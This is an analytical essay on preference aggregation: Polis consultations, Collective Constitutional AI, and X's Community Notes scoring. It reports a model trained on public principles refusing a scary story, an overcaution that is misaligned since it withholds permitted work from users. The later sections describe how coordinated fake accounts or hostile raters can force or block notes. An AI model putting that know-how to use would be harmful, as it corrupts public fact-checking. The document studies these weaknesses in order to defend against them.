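The best-known government use of Polis was a 2015 consultation in Taiwan about Uber, which was connecting passengers with drivers of private cars. Civic technologists ran it through vTaiwan, a process for involving the public in new regulation. They invited taxi and Uber drivers and advertised on Facebook to reach people of different regions and genders. Close to 2,000 people took part, and about 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. After moderation and the removal of people who cast fewer than seven votes, 98 statements and 1,238 people remained.

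Small and colleagues report that the participants formed two groups, one in favour of Uber and similar services and one against. This division accounted for 22 percent of the variation in votes. The next dimension, which seemed to reflect attitudes to regulation, accounted for only 6.2 percent, because most people on both sides wanted some regulation. Both groups supported passenger safety, compulsory liability insurance, fair rules and better taxi services. Agreement also depended on wording. Uber's opponents tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but they accepted that taxi services could improve.

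Transport researchers then discussed the issue at a public meeting on 27 August (archive.tw, 2015). Audrey Tang, who later became Taiwan's digital minister, credited the consultation with creating a legal category for "e-taxis". In a transcript on archive.tw, Tang says that e-taxi drivers need a form of taxi licence and can charge more when demand is high, such as in the rain, but never less than the metered fare.

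The rules for e-taxis did not settle whether private cars could carry paying passengers. In December 2016 policymakers agreed to raise the maximum fine from T$150,000 to T$25 million, which Fortune (2016) described as the highest in the world for such services. Uber complained that the decision was "taken without consultation". The Taipei Times (2016) reported that lawmakers from all sides supported the change and that the transport ministry hoped Uber would then offer legal taxi services. An editorial in the Taipei Times (2016) later that month said the ministry wanted Uber to be regulated, taxed and insured. It also cited a poll in which 76.4 percent of people in Taiwan's six special municipalities, its largest cities, wanted Uber to stay in the market.

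In January 2017, the ministry still refused to allow services that matched private cars with passengers (Wu, Chen and Kuo, 2017, *Government holds firm in talks with Uber*). Uber later returned by working with rental-car companies. Nearly two years after that, the ministry proposed changing the rental rules as well, and Uber said the proposal threatened the livelihoods of 10,000 drivers.

The government's demands for insurance and regulation matched what both groups had endorsed, though the government might have made them anyway. Agreement across the groups narrowed the dispute in this case but did not settle the central question that divided them. That question was left to ordinary politics, and the government sided with Uber's opponents.

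### Choosing principles for a chatbot

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used Polis to let members of the public write rules for a language model. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) say they believe the resulting model was the first that developers had fine-tuned on principles gathered from the public in this way. They built on Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model compares possible answers against a written list of principles, called a constitution. The model's judgements replace some of the human ratings used in RLHF.

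A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because others had submitted many unusable statements in a pilot. They supplied 21 opening statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to cast at least 30 votes before they could add a statement. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

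The researchers cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and proposals that training on principles could not implement, such as a request that the AI report illegal activity. Polis found two opinion groups. The researchers then ranked the statements by group-informed consensus and worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723, which a statement could reach with about 85 percent agreement in each group. They chose the cut-off to keep the two constitutions comparable, not on the basis of a theory of consent.

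The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, which left 75 principles, such as "Choose the response that is most fair and impartial." They estimate that about half of the concepts also appeared in Anthropic's constitution. The public's version put more weight on objectivity, balanced information and access for people with disabilities. It also tended to describe behaviour to encourage, whereas Anthropic's more often described behaviour to avoid.

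Requiring support from both groups excluded both sides of some disputes. Under one statement, the AI would put the common good above individual preferences. Under another, it would put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups to enter the constitution. This spares each group a principle it dislikes but gives the model no guidance on which value to put first. The researchers also left the model to resolve conflicts between accepted principles.

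### How the public's model behaved

The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping the data, settings and random seeds the same. The two models were almost equally capable. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the model trained on the public constitution scored 72.3 percent and the other scored 72.4. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they scored 85.6 and 85.2 percent, respectively.

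The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of BBQ, a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information to answer. The difference was especially large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility.

Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness between the two models. The gap in harmlessness was small, at 22 Elo points, which is equivalent to the higher-scoring model winning about 53 percent of direct comparisons. Huang and colleagues write that the company's model was the more harmless one, but their table labels the same scores "harmfulness", which would reverse the result.

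On questions from US opinion surveys, the two models had about the same political lean. But the answers of the public's model were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the public's model refusing more often to give opinions. It was, however, more willing to answer factual questions that some people dispute. When asked whether the moon landings were faked, it explained the evidence that they were real, while the company's model declined to take a view.

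Participants voted on short, general principles without seeing how a model would apply them. They approved a rule favouring the response that is "least scary", and the model trained on the public's principles refused a request for a very scary story about death. People who dislike frightening chatbots may still want ghost stories. Huang and colleagues suggest addressing this by showing participants examples of model behaviour or asking them to judge particular cases.

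The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles. They also had only one model for each constitution, which makes it hard to tell which principles caused the differences in behaviour. The comparison tests the public's list of principles against the company's, and a different way of choosing principles from the public's votes could have substantially changed both the public's list and the results.

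### Other rules applied to the same votes

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority", because principles that most participants chose would govern the model. Every selected principle did have majority support, but that was not enough for a statement to be selected. If one group were twice the size of the other, a statement with 90 percent agreement in the larger group and 60 percent in the smaller would have 80 percent agreement overall, but its score would be 0.54, well below the cut-off.

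Such cases may have been rare. The median score of the 275 statements was 0.70, and with two groups a statement can score that high only if at least 70 percent of each group agrees with it. So at least half of the statements had strong support in both groups. Choosing the statements with the most agreement overall would probably have produced a similar list, and the result is little guide to how the score behaves when groups are deeply divided. The researchers published the votes, so anyone can check this by ranking the statements both ways and counting how many principles change.

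Similar checks are possible for Taiwan's consultation on UberX. The web page *UberX 自用車載客* applies about ten selection rules to the consultation's votes. They include approval voting, which picks the statements with the most agreement overall, and proportional rules, which are meant to give each body of opinion its share of the chosen statements.

*The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations* is a randomised trial that compared Polis's summary of a discussion with summaries by two other algorithms. Gelauff reports that participants felt better represented by a method from social choice theory than by Polis. However, that method aims to portray all perspectives, and a set of statements can represent everyone without including any that everyone accepts.

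Most accounts of consultations report only the rule that the organisers used. They show that thousands of people can produce a usable list that contains points of agreement, but a simple vote count might have found the same points. Dong and colleagues ran several rules on the same ratings, using CoVal and other datasets, so their tests are better evidence about which rule to choose.

### How much power developers hand over

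A selection rule protects a minority only if the developer acts on the result. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, propose a scale for how much power a developer gives to a public process:

- Level 0: the developer decides alone.
- Level 1: public input informs the developer's decision.
- Level 2: the process produces a complete decision, which takes effect unless the developer amends or vetoes it by a procedure or criteria set in advance.
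- Level 3: the decision is binding.
- Level 4: agreed conditions, such as the planned release of a new model, automatically start a binding process.
- Level 5: democratic processes also determine when and how the public decides.

They place Collective Constitutional AI at the step from level 0 to level 1. Anthropic trained a research model on the full list and used one clause from it to train a model it released. To reach level 2, Anthropic would have had to decide in advance how it would edit the public's statements and on what grounds it could reject them.

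By 2025 most leading developers had experimented with public input. Ovadya and colleagues cite OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI grant programme, Google DeepMind's STELA project and Meta's Community Forums, the last of which they also place at level 1. Their scale measures how much power a developer hands over, not how votes are combined, so a project at any level could use majority voting or require agreement across groups. The choice of rule matters more as the level rises. At level 1 a developer can still correct a result that treats a minority badly, or ignore one that protects it, but at level 3 the result stands.

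## Observations of Community Notes on social media

On Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, agreement between opposing sides directly determines which notes the public sees, whereas the organiser of a Polis consultation can ignore its results. Volunteers write short notes about posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X displays a note beneath the post only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The company, then called Twitter, launched the system as Birdwatch in January 2021. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that contributors had written 1.85 million notes and submitted 126.9 million ratings by January 2025.

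Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced similar systems. Meta has fully launched notes only in the United States, where they replaced its professional fact-checking programme, and is testing them in 16 Latin American countries, according to its *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026. Nearly all the evidence comes from X, because X publishes its code and ratings. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that Meta and TikTok share neither.

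### How the algorithm scores a note

Polis sorts people into groups, whereas X's algorithm gives every rater and every note a position on a single line. It counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and models each rating as

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is the overall mean, i_u is the leniency of rater u, i_n is the helpfulness of note n, and f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The algorithm has no information about anyone's politics. It finds the values that best reproduce the existing ratings, with a penalty for large values, so people who rate notes alike get similar values of f_u. The basic rule publishes a note if i_n is above 0.40 and f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5.

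Suppose that μ is 0.4, that all raters are equally lenient (i_u = 0), and that 90 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 10 have a viewpoint of −1. Two notes each receive 90 "helpful" ratings and 10 "not helpful" ones. Ignoring the penalty, the best-fitting values are:

| Note | Helpful, 90 raters at +1 | Helpful, 10 raters at −1 | Viewpoint f_n | Helpfulness i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 100% | 0% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
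| Bridging | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.5 |

For the one-sided note, the formula predicts 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 for the large camp and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 for the small one, which fits every rating exactly. The viewpoint term accounts for most of the large camp's support, so the helpfulness term is only 0.1, and another 900 supporters at +1 would not change it. The bridging note has the same total support, but viewpoint can't account for it, so the helpfulness term is 0.5 and X publishes the note.

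In this simplified case, a note's helpfulness is the average of the two camps' approval rates, minus μ. The rule differs from maximin because it gives the same score to a note with approval rates of 100 and 60 percent as to one with 80 percent from both camps. To score above 0.40, however, a note needs average approval above 80 percent, so more than 60 percent of each camp must find it helpful.

*Two Fault Lines* (2026) observes that the number of viewpoint dimensions determines how many kinds of disagreement the publication rule can detect, and X uses one, "to avoid overfitting". In practice this dimension closely matches left–right politics, so the guarantee does not cover other divisions. If a religious minority made up 15 percent of each political camp, and all its members rejected a note that everyone else found helpful, the note would score 0.45 and still appear.

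X also counts a volunteer's ratings only after they have submitted at least ten, and its algorithm discards raters who consistently diverge from the consensus. This removes careless raters but could also exclude sincere dissenters. X has added further defences against coordinated groups that try to fake agreement.

### Effects on sharing and trust

*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on the system's first four years. In a randomised test published in 2022, users who saw notes on posts were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or share those posts. Later studies followed real posts and had to estimate how far each would have spread without its note. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who help run the system, cite one estimate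 that reposts fall by 46 percent after a note appears and another that notes reduce the spread of misleading posts by 62 percent on average.

Readers trust the explanations in notes more than generic misinformation warnings. But after a note appears, anger in replies rises by 13.2 percent and moral outrage by 16 percent, so a note that raters on both sides find helpful doesn't necessarily calm the argument.

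The published notes seem accurate on at least one disputed subject. Miller and colleagues cite a study which found that 97 percent of the notes it examined about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. This finding eases the worry that requiring agreement will favour errors both sides share.

These findings concern the effects of the notes, not the effects of using bridging to choose them. Readers may respond to a clear explanation with a source, and might respond the same way to a note that professional fact-checkers or a simple majority had chosen.

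### How few notes appear

Most notes never reach the public. Truong and colleagues compiled the figures up to mid-2025. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis of X's data by the R Street Institute, a think tank, covers the following autumn and winter.

| Period | Notes | Share published |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 to January 2025 | X, all notes | 8.3% |
| March 2024 (peak) | X, all notes | 13.1% |
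| May 2025 | X, all notes | 8.2% |
| 2025, after the March launch | Meta, all notes | about 6% |
| September 2025 to March 2026 | X, written by people | 8.9% |
| September 2025 to March 2026 | X, written by AI | 18.0% |

The human and AI notes in the last two rows have a combined rate of about 9.6 percent. Raters judged few of the unpublished notes unhelpful. In January 2025, 4 percent of all notes on X had an unhelpful verdict and 88.1 percent were undecided, although 59.7 percent of individual ratings were "helpful".

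Published notes often arrive late. In the data to January 2025, the average delay was 26 hours, while a post typically gets half of its reposts within about six hours. A few very slow notes raise the average. In the R Street data, the median time to a verdict, favourable or not, was about 6 hours and the mean was 21 to 22 hours. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, published a public comment that links criticism of this slowness to X's trial of a new scoring method in November 2025 (Oversight Board (2025)).

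### Missing agreement or missing ratings

A note may be undecided because its raters disagree or because too few people have rated it. A note effectively needs about ten ratings before X can publish it, and Miller and colleagues report that 54 percent of undecided notes in June 2026 had fewer.

The number of ratings matters because the penalty in the formula pulls every note's helpfulness score towards zero until enough ratings outweigh it. Suppose a note popular with both sides would score 0.5 with unlimited ratings, and the penalty is equivalent to two extra ratings pulling the score to zero. The note would score 0.36 after five ratings, 0.42 after ten and 0.48 after fifty, and would first pass the threshold at the ninth rating.

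Truong and colleagues ran X's algorithm on simulated, honest raters whose true opinions they knew. When all 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm failed to publish only 1.3 percent of the notes that deserved publication. When ratings were as unevenly spread as on X, it failed to publish more than 40 percent, even in the most favourable conditions. The researchers also made the notes' true helpfulness more varied in the second test, so sparse ratings may not explain the whole difference. But the deserving notes had support from both sides, so the requirement for agreement does not explain why some went unpublished.

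Many Community Notes remain undecided even after dozens of people have rated them. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, studied posts that users had flagged as potentially misleading. X published 21 percent of the human-written notes with at least 10 ratings, 27 percent of those with at least 30, and 29 percent of those with at least 50. In the last group, 4 percent of the notes were judged unhelpful and about two thirds were still undecided. More raters would therefore help many notes get published, but most would probably remain unpublished. Notes with many ratings may be attached to unusually divisive posts, which would make this estimate too pessimistic.

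The R Street Institute tried to separate the two causes using X's status codes. By its reading, 7,040 of roughly 22,500 undecided AI notes lacked ratings, and a filter had blocked the rest because their support was one-sided. The causes overlap, however, because support can look one-sided when nobody from the other side has rated the note.

The institute projects that about 6,200 of the 7,040 notes would appear if they had enough ratings, because 88.8 percent of AI notes with a verdict were rated helpful. This projection is probably far too high, because it leaves out notes that stay undecided however many people rate them. The AI writer that Li and Bakker tested had a success rate of 92 percent by the same measure, but X published only 29 percent of the writer's notes that had at least 50 ratings.

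Notes are least likely to be shown where opinion is most divided. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) analyse 1.9 million notes and data on political opinion in 13 countries in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, and conclude that the requirement for cross-partisan support causes this. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a report that readers never saw 74 percent of the accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election. X can leave a post without a note when raters disagree, but a chatbot that withheld its answer until both sides approved it would be refusing the question.

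### What a simple vote would publish

Until 28 February 2022, X published a note if at least 84 percent of the people who rated it found it helpful, whoever they were. Both notes in the example above would have passed under that rule. Researchers usually call it "majority rule", though the threshold is much higher than a majority.

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) applied the old rule and the bridging rule to notes from July 2021 to September 2022. The old rule classified a larger share of notes as helpful or unhelpful. The bridging rule classified more notes as the months passed, but never as large a share as the old rule.

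Reaching fewer verdicts could be worthwhile if the published notes were better. Bertani and colleagues asked ten independent evaluators to judge 80 notes from before the change and 80 from after it. The later notes scored higher on average (28.8 against 15.5), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155). The two sets also came from different months, when contributors were writing about different events. A better test would ask people on both sides to judge notes from a single period that the two rules classify differently.

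### From choosing notes to writing them

A bridging rule can only select from the notes people have written. No proposed note became public on 91 percent of the posts that had one, according to a study by De and colleagues that Mohammadi and colleagues cite. In 2025, De and colleagues proposed a remedy called Supernotes, which uses a language model to combine several proposed notes on a post into one better note. They tested it on recruited participants, not on X.

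Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, went further and proposed letting AI systems write notes from scratch while only people rate them. They also suggested a way to train the writers, which they call *reinforcement learning from community feedback*:

1. Train a reward model on past ratings to predict how different kinds of rater would rate a new note.
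2. Combine these predictions to estimate the note's helpfulness term, i_n.
3. Train the language model to write notes for which this estimate is high.

Ordinary RLHF could reward a note for delighting one large group. Under this proposal, the one-sided note in the example would earn 0.1 and the bridging note 0.5, despite having the same average rating. According to the proposal, a model trained this way might learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong, or safely bland, and too many AI notes could exhaust the volunteers who rate them.

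X admitted the first AI note writer in September 2025. Outside developers can run their own AI writers, but each must pass automatic checks on 50 trial notes, and its daily limit then depends on how many of its notes succeed. The largest, X's Community Writer, uses a version of Grok that X trained on what raters had found helpful. Another model predicts whether each draft will be published and rejects weak ones. The system also deletes its notes when early ratings look unpromising, sometimes after only three ratings. X is also testing collaborative notes, which an AI drafts and then revises after feedback from contributors. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) compares successive versions of these notes.

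In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41 percent of proposed notes and 52 percent of published ones, while its notes received 22 percent of all ratings. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes published each day by people and AI rose 86 percent between September 2025 and September 2026. Human writers still matter, since 30 percent of the posts with a published note had no proposal from an AI.

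The news site Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 percent of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, replied that people clearly value these notes. Raters can still reject any note, but they can approve only notes that someone has proposed, so the operators of a few AI writers now strongly influence which corrections raters can choose from.

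### How raters of different viewpoints judge AI notes

Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It wrote 1,614 notes. They compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. X labels AI notes, so raters knew which notes were written by AI. The table shows the average share of "helpful" ratings that a note received from each kind of rater, as classified by X's viewpoint scores.

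| Raters | AI notes | Human notes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% | +11.5 |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% | +12.8 |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% | +5.7 |

All three groups rated the AI notes higher than the human notes, so the AI notes score higher on both the maximin and mean objectives. But the gap between left-leaning and right-leaning raters was 6.4 points for the AI notes, compared with 0.6 for the human notes. Someone who wanted only equal approval would therefore choose the human notes, even though every group liked them less. Stray and colleagues avoid this mistake by considering only answers on the Pareto frontier.

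The AI notes' advantage among right-leaning raters may be even smaller than the table suggests. Li and Bakker fitted a model that allows for differences between notes and between raters, and estimated the advantage on the 0-to-1 scale at about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, they gave both the same rating 71 percent of the time, preferred the AI note 16 percent and the human note 13 percent.

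Raters were more likely to say that AI notes cited good sources and less likely to call them argumentative or biased. They were also more likely to say that an AI note wasn't needed, often because the writer had corrected a joke or an opinion as if it were a factual claim.

X published 13.1 percent of these AI notes and 18.0 percent of the human ones, even though the AI notes had better ratings. The AI writer could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings. Among notes written within an hour of each other on the same post, publication rates were nearly equal, at 21.6 and 22.8 percent. The R Street Institute found that AI notes succeed twice as often as human notes, but it compared notes on different posts, so some of that difference probably reflects which posts the AI writers covered.

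### The algorithm, the volunteers and the platform

X introduced bridging for everyone at once in 2022. Bertani and colleagues found that contributors afterwards divided less clearly into two opposing camps, though the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32 to 39 percent. The weaker division also appeared among people who had contributed both before and after the switch, so newcomers can't fully explain it. But X had told contributors about the new rule in a banner, and the events they were writing about had also changed, so the data can't show how much of the difference came from the scoring formula.

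Contributors gain "rating impact" when their rating matches a note's eventual status, and newcomers need enough of it before they can write notes. Contributors may therefore mark a note "helpful" because they expect others to, which would make agreement across viewpoints look stronger than it is. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) reports that the behaviour of minority-aligned contributors and participation on controversial content both changed after X introduced this score.

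Possible causes of the fall in the publication rate between March 2024 and May 2025 include more divisive posts, fewer ratings per note and changes to the algorithm. The share of note writers still active six months after their first note also fell, from 63 percent in early 2023 to 44 percent in late 2024. Indicator found that the number of people writing notes each month fell overall in 2025 but grew by 8 percent among those writing in Japanese.

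Volunteers also choose which notes to rate, so agreement among them may not match agreement among the public. X could measure the effect of the bridging rule by randomly assigning posts to it or to the old 84 percent threshold, then comparing how far misleading posts spread and how much readers on each side trust the notes.

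## Analyses and simulations of manipulation

The earlier calculations treated people's ratings as honest, but someone who knows how a developer will combine the ratings may get an answer they like better by misreporting their own. An and Du compare a model's annotators and users to voters, some of whom may want to steer the result. Rules that protect the least satisfied people could be especially vulnerable to manipulation, because they give everyone a reason to seem dissatisfied.

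### Exaggeration under each rule

In the 100-user example, each of four rules lets some group gain by misreporting. The last column shows how the group's real approval of the chosen answer changes.

| Rule | Honest result | False report | New result | Group's real approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | R | B rates R at 0.2 instead of 0.5 | Q | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Maximin | R | A rates Q and R at 0 | P | 0.5 to 0.9 |
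| Mean objective | Q | A rates Q at 0.3 instead of 0.7 | P | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Minimax regret | Q | C rates Q at 0 instead of 0.3 | R | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Borda score | Q | 21 to 49 members of A rank Q below R | P | 0.7 to 0.9 |

Maximin is easy to exploit because it depends only on each answer's lowest score, whoever gives it. If it uses individual scores instead of group scores, a single member of A can rate Q and R at 0 so that P wins with a lowest score of 0.1. One person can then impose the answer that all 45 users in B and C rank last. If everyone gave 1 to their favourite and 0 to the rest, all three answers would tie with a lowest score of 0.

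Under the mean objective, a group's influence grows with its size. C wants R, but even if its members rate R at 1 and the other answers at 0, R averages only 0.575 against Q's 0.625. The only change C can force is from Q to P, which its members like even less. A can get P if as few as nine of its 55 members rate P at 1 and Q at 0.

The mean objective has a different weakness, since it protects minorities only while the majority is honest. If more than half of the users share a favourite answer and rate it 1 and everything else 0, that answer averages above 0.5 and every other answer averages below 0.5, whatever the remaining users report. A united majority that exaggerates can therefore turn the mean objective into majority rule.

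### What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out

A better formula cannot remove the problem entirely. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that strategic voting is possible under every significant voting system that doesn't use chance. The economist Mark Satterthwaite published an independent proof in 1975. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers any rule that meets three conditions:

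- It selects a single winner without using chance.
- At least three options can win.
- People may rank the options in any order.

Under such a rule, either one person's ranking always decides the result, or in some situation somebody can get a result they prefer by misreporting. Gibbard's more general theorem extends the problem to rules that use scores. The Schulze method and veto rules can therefore be manipulated too, once they have a fixed way to break ties.

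The theorem does not show how often such situations arise or how much people can gain. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) measures the gain for rules that produce a complete ranking, as the ratio of a voter's utility after misreporting to their utility after voting honestly. In the table above, the equivalent ratios run from about 1.3 to 1.8. In the worst case, the ratio is large for every rule the paper examines.

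Misreporting also takes effort, because voters need to know roughly how others will vote. In the table's Borda case, Q doesn't fall behind P if 20 or fewer members of A rank Q below R. If all 55 do it, R wins with a Borda score of 0.575 against P's 0.55, and A gets its least favourite answer. A's members would have to coordinate so that only some of them misreport.

### Rules that remove the reward for exaggerating

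Each condition of the theorem suggests a way around it. One is to restrict the preferences people can have. Suppose five people place their ideal answer about immigration on a scale from 0 (most restrictive) to 100 (most open), at 20, 50, 60, 65 and 70, and each prefers answers closer to their own position. The median is 60. The person at 70 gains nothing by claiming to be at 100, because the median stays at 60. Claiming a position below 60 would move the median further from 70.

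Maximin would instead choose 45, the midpoint between the two extremes, because it minimises the largest distance from anyone's ideal. The person at 70 can raise the midpoint to 60 by claiming to be at 100. If the person at 20 then claims to be at 0, the midpoint falls to 50, the centre of the scale, regardless of anyone's true ideal.

*Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems* (Chan, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) surveys the theory behind this contrast. Economists developed the theory partly to decide where to put public buildings. Choosing the median minimises people's total distance from the chosen point, and the farthest person's distance is at most twice the smallest achievable maximum. No rule without randomness can guarantee a lower factor while removing the incentive to lie. A lottery between the two extremes and their midpoint lowers the factor to 1.5 on average. These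 results assume that answers differ along a single line, but two answers about immigration can also differ in tone, detail and accuracy.

Another approach is to ask people only which options they object to. *Not in My Backyard! Temporal Voting Over Public Chores* (Elkind, Neoh and Teh, 2025) studies a series of decisions about local projects that some residents oppose. No individual has a reason to lie if the rule minimises the total number of objections, but if it minimises the burden on the worst-off person, people can gain by appearing more burdened than they are. Suppose two residents have no objection to this year's project and each opposes a different one of next year's two options. If one of them falsely claims to object to this year's project, the rule will spare that person next year.

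Honesty is safe when minimising total objections only because the model assumes that people care only about avoiding answers they oppose. In the 100-user example, with acceptability starting at 0.4, nobody finds R unacceptable, so R has the fewest objections. But A's members prefer Q to R, and if they call R unacceptable, Q wins with only C's 15 objections. Counting objections therefore doesn't prevent exaggeration when people also care which acceptable answer they get.

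*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that some rules for training AI can make it best for people to report their preferences honestly, by counting only which response each person prefers and not how strongly. Under one such rule, people vote separately on each choice between two responses. With only two options, they have no reason to vote against the one they prefer. The result assumes that a person's total benefit is the sum of the benefits from separate choices. A majority vote on each choice would still give a minority no protection.

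Another such rule is *random dictatorship*, which picks a person at random and follows that person's preferences. It would select P with probability 0.55, Q with probability 0.30 and R with probability 0.15. Nobody can gain by lying, because a person's report matters only when that person is picked. But the rule doesn't serve the least satisfied group well. C's members could expect average approval of 0.22, compared with 0.3 under Q and 0.5 under R.

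A weaker goal is to limit what each group can gain by misreporting. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes *population-bounded manipulability*. Under this condition, a group that makes up a share w of the population should not be able to raise the probability of its favourite answer above γ₁w + γ₂ by misreporting, where γ₁ is positive and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1. Group C, with 15 percent of the population, could get R at most 15 percent of the time if γ₁ = 1, and at most 57.5 percent if γ₁ = 0.5.

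Random dictatorship meets the strictest version of this limit, while idealised RLHF and Nash learning don't meet any version. Developers can't implement random dictatorship from pairwise comparisons alone, because populations with different favourites can produce identical comparison data. Kim and colleagues therefore estimate which population shares are consistent with the data and build a policy from those estimates. Their method stops a group from gaining too much influence, but individuals may still benefit from misreporting their preferences. It also chooses answers at random in rough proportion to their support, so it doesn't identify one broadly acceptable answer.

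### False agreement on Community Notes

Bridging should be harder to game than a simple vote, because a crowd of accounts with the same apparent viewpoint adds little to a note's score. An attacker has to fake agreement between people who usually disagree. Selvam and colleagues studied how hard this would be, using X's published ratings up to January 2025 and the core of its scoring formula. In their simulation, coordinated accounts acquired a wide range of apparent viewpoints. The researchers then estimated how many ratings from these accounts it would take to push each recent note over the publication threshold.

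The table gives the share of notes that fewer than ten ratings could push over the threshold. The middle column uses the range of viewpoints that the simulated accounts achieved, and the last column uses the wider range among real raters.

| Notes | Achieved range | Full range |
|---|---|---|
| Low enough for a "not helpful" verdict | 0% | 0% |
| Lowest-scoring quarter | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Lowest-scoring half | 7.0% | 10.7% |
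| All notes below the publication threshold | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The headline figure of 10.7 percent is therefore based on more extreme viewpoints than the simulated accounts reached. Most of the vulnerable notes already had some support, and no note that raters had clearly rejected could cross the threshold this easily.

Selvam and colleagues estimate that manipulating one note would cost about $30, nearly all of it for maintaining ten accounts with verified phone numbers for a month. The estimate covers only the core formula, without X's other safeguards. It also assumes that nobody else responds, although a published note draws attention and further ratings could lower its score again. However, the researchers used an approximate search for the most effective ratings, so an attacker might need fewer ratings than they found.

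Their analysis also found that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score. X's formula in effect fits a straight line to the ratings, with raters' viewpoints along the horizontal axis, and a note's helpfulness score is the height of the line at the centre. When nearly all the ratings come from one part of the range, the formula has to estimate what people in the middle would think from the ratings of people elsewhere. A negative rating can then tilt the line in a way that raises its height at the centre.

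### Checking scores against solicited ratings

X already had several defences. It looks for accounts with suspiciously similar rating patterns, recalculates scores without the most active raters, and requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale. The four-rating requirement adds little protection against false agreement, because the false support already seems to come from both sides. Reusing accounts on many notes would reduce the resources needed for each attack but make the accounts easier to detect.

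After this research, X began comparing each note's overall score with a score calculated only from ratings that it solicits from contributors. If the two differ too much, X withholds the note. Attackers can't choose which notes X will ask them to rate. In the researchers' cost model, if X sampled 1 percent of eligible raters for each note, an attacker would need a hundred times as many accounts, at a cost of about $3,000 a note. That figure illustrates the value of sampling but doesn't measure how well X's check works.

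Other defences would make the system less useful. Stricter identity checks would exclude some honest volunteers, and a higher threshold would delay notes or keep more of them hidden. X could also publish less of its data, but outside researchers rely on that data to find faults.

Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, and the lead author was an intern on the team. They disclose these ties, which allowed them to deploy a defence before publishing the weakness. They also have an interest in showing the system is now safer, so a test by outsiders would be valuable.

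### Hostile raters who block helpful notes

Truong and colleagues at Indiana University studied the opposite problem, in which raters try to keep helpful notes from appearing. They simulated 10,750 raters giving 1.84 million ratings to 20,000 notes, then ran X's open-source algorithm on the ratings. The hostile raters rated most notes honestly but reversed their ratings of notes that deserved publication.

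When about 12 percent of raters consistently reversed their ratings, the algorithm published none of the deserving notes. These hostile raters did not need to coordinate. If they reversed their ratings only about 70 percent of the time, more than 20 percent of raters had to be hostile to produce the same result.

The breakdown occurs because X's filter for unreliable raters stops working. The filter excludes people whose ratings match the eventual verdicts less than two thirds of the time. This removes most of the hostile raters while they are rare. Once they make up about 12 percent of raters, they influence the verdicts so much that their own ratings match often enough to pass the filter.

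The simplified version of the formula shows why so few people can matter once the filter fails. A note that 90 percent of each camp finds helpful scores 0.5. If hostile raters make up about 11 percent of each camp and all reject the note, its approval falls to 80 percent and its score to the threshold of 0.40.

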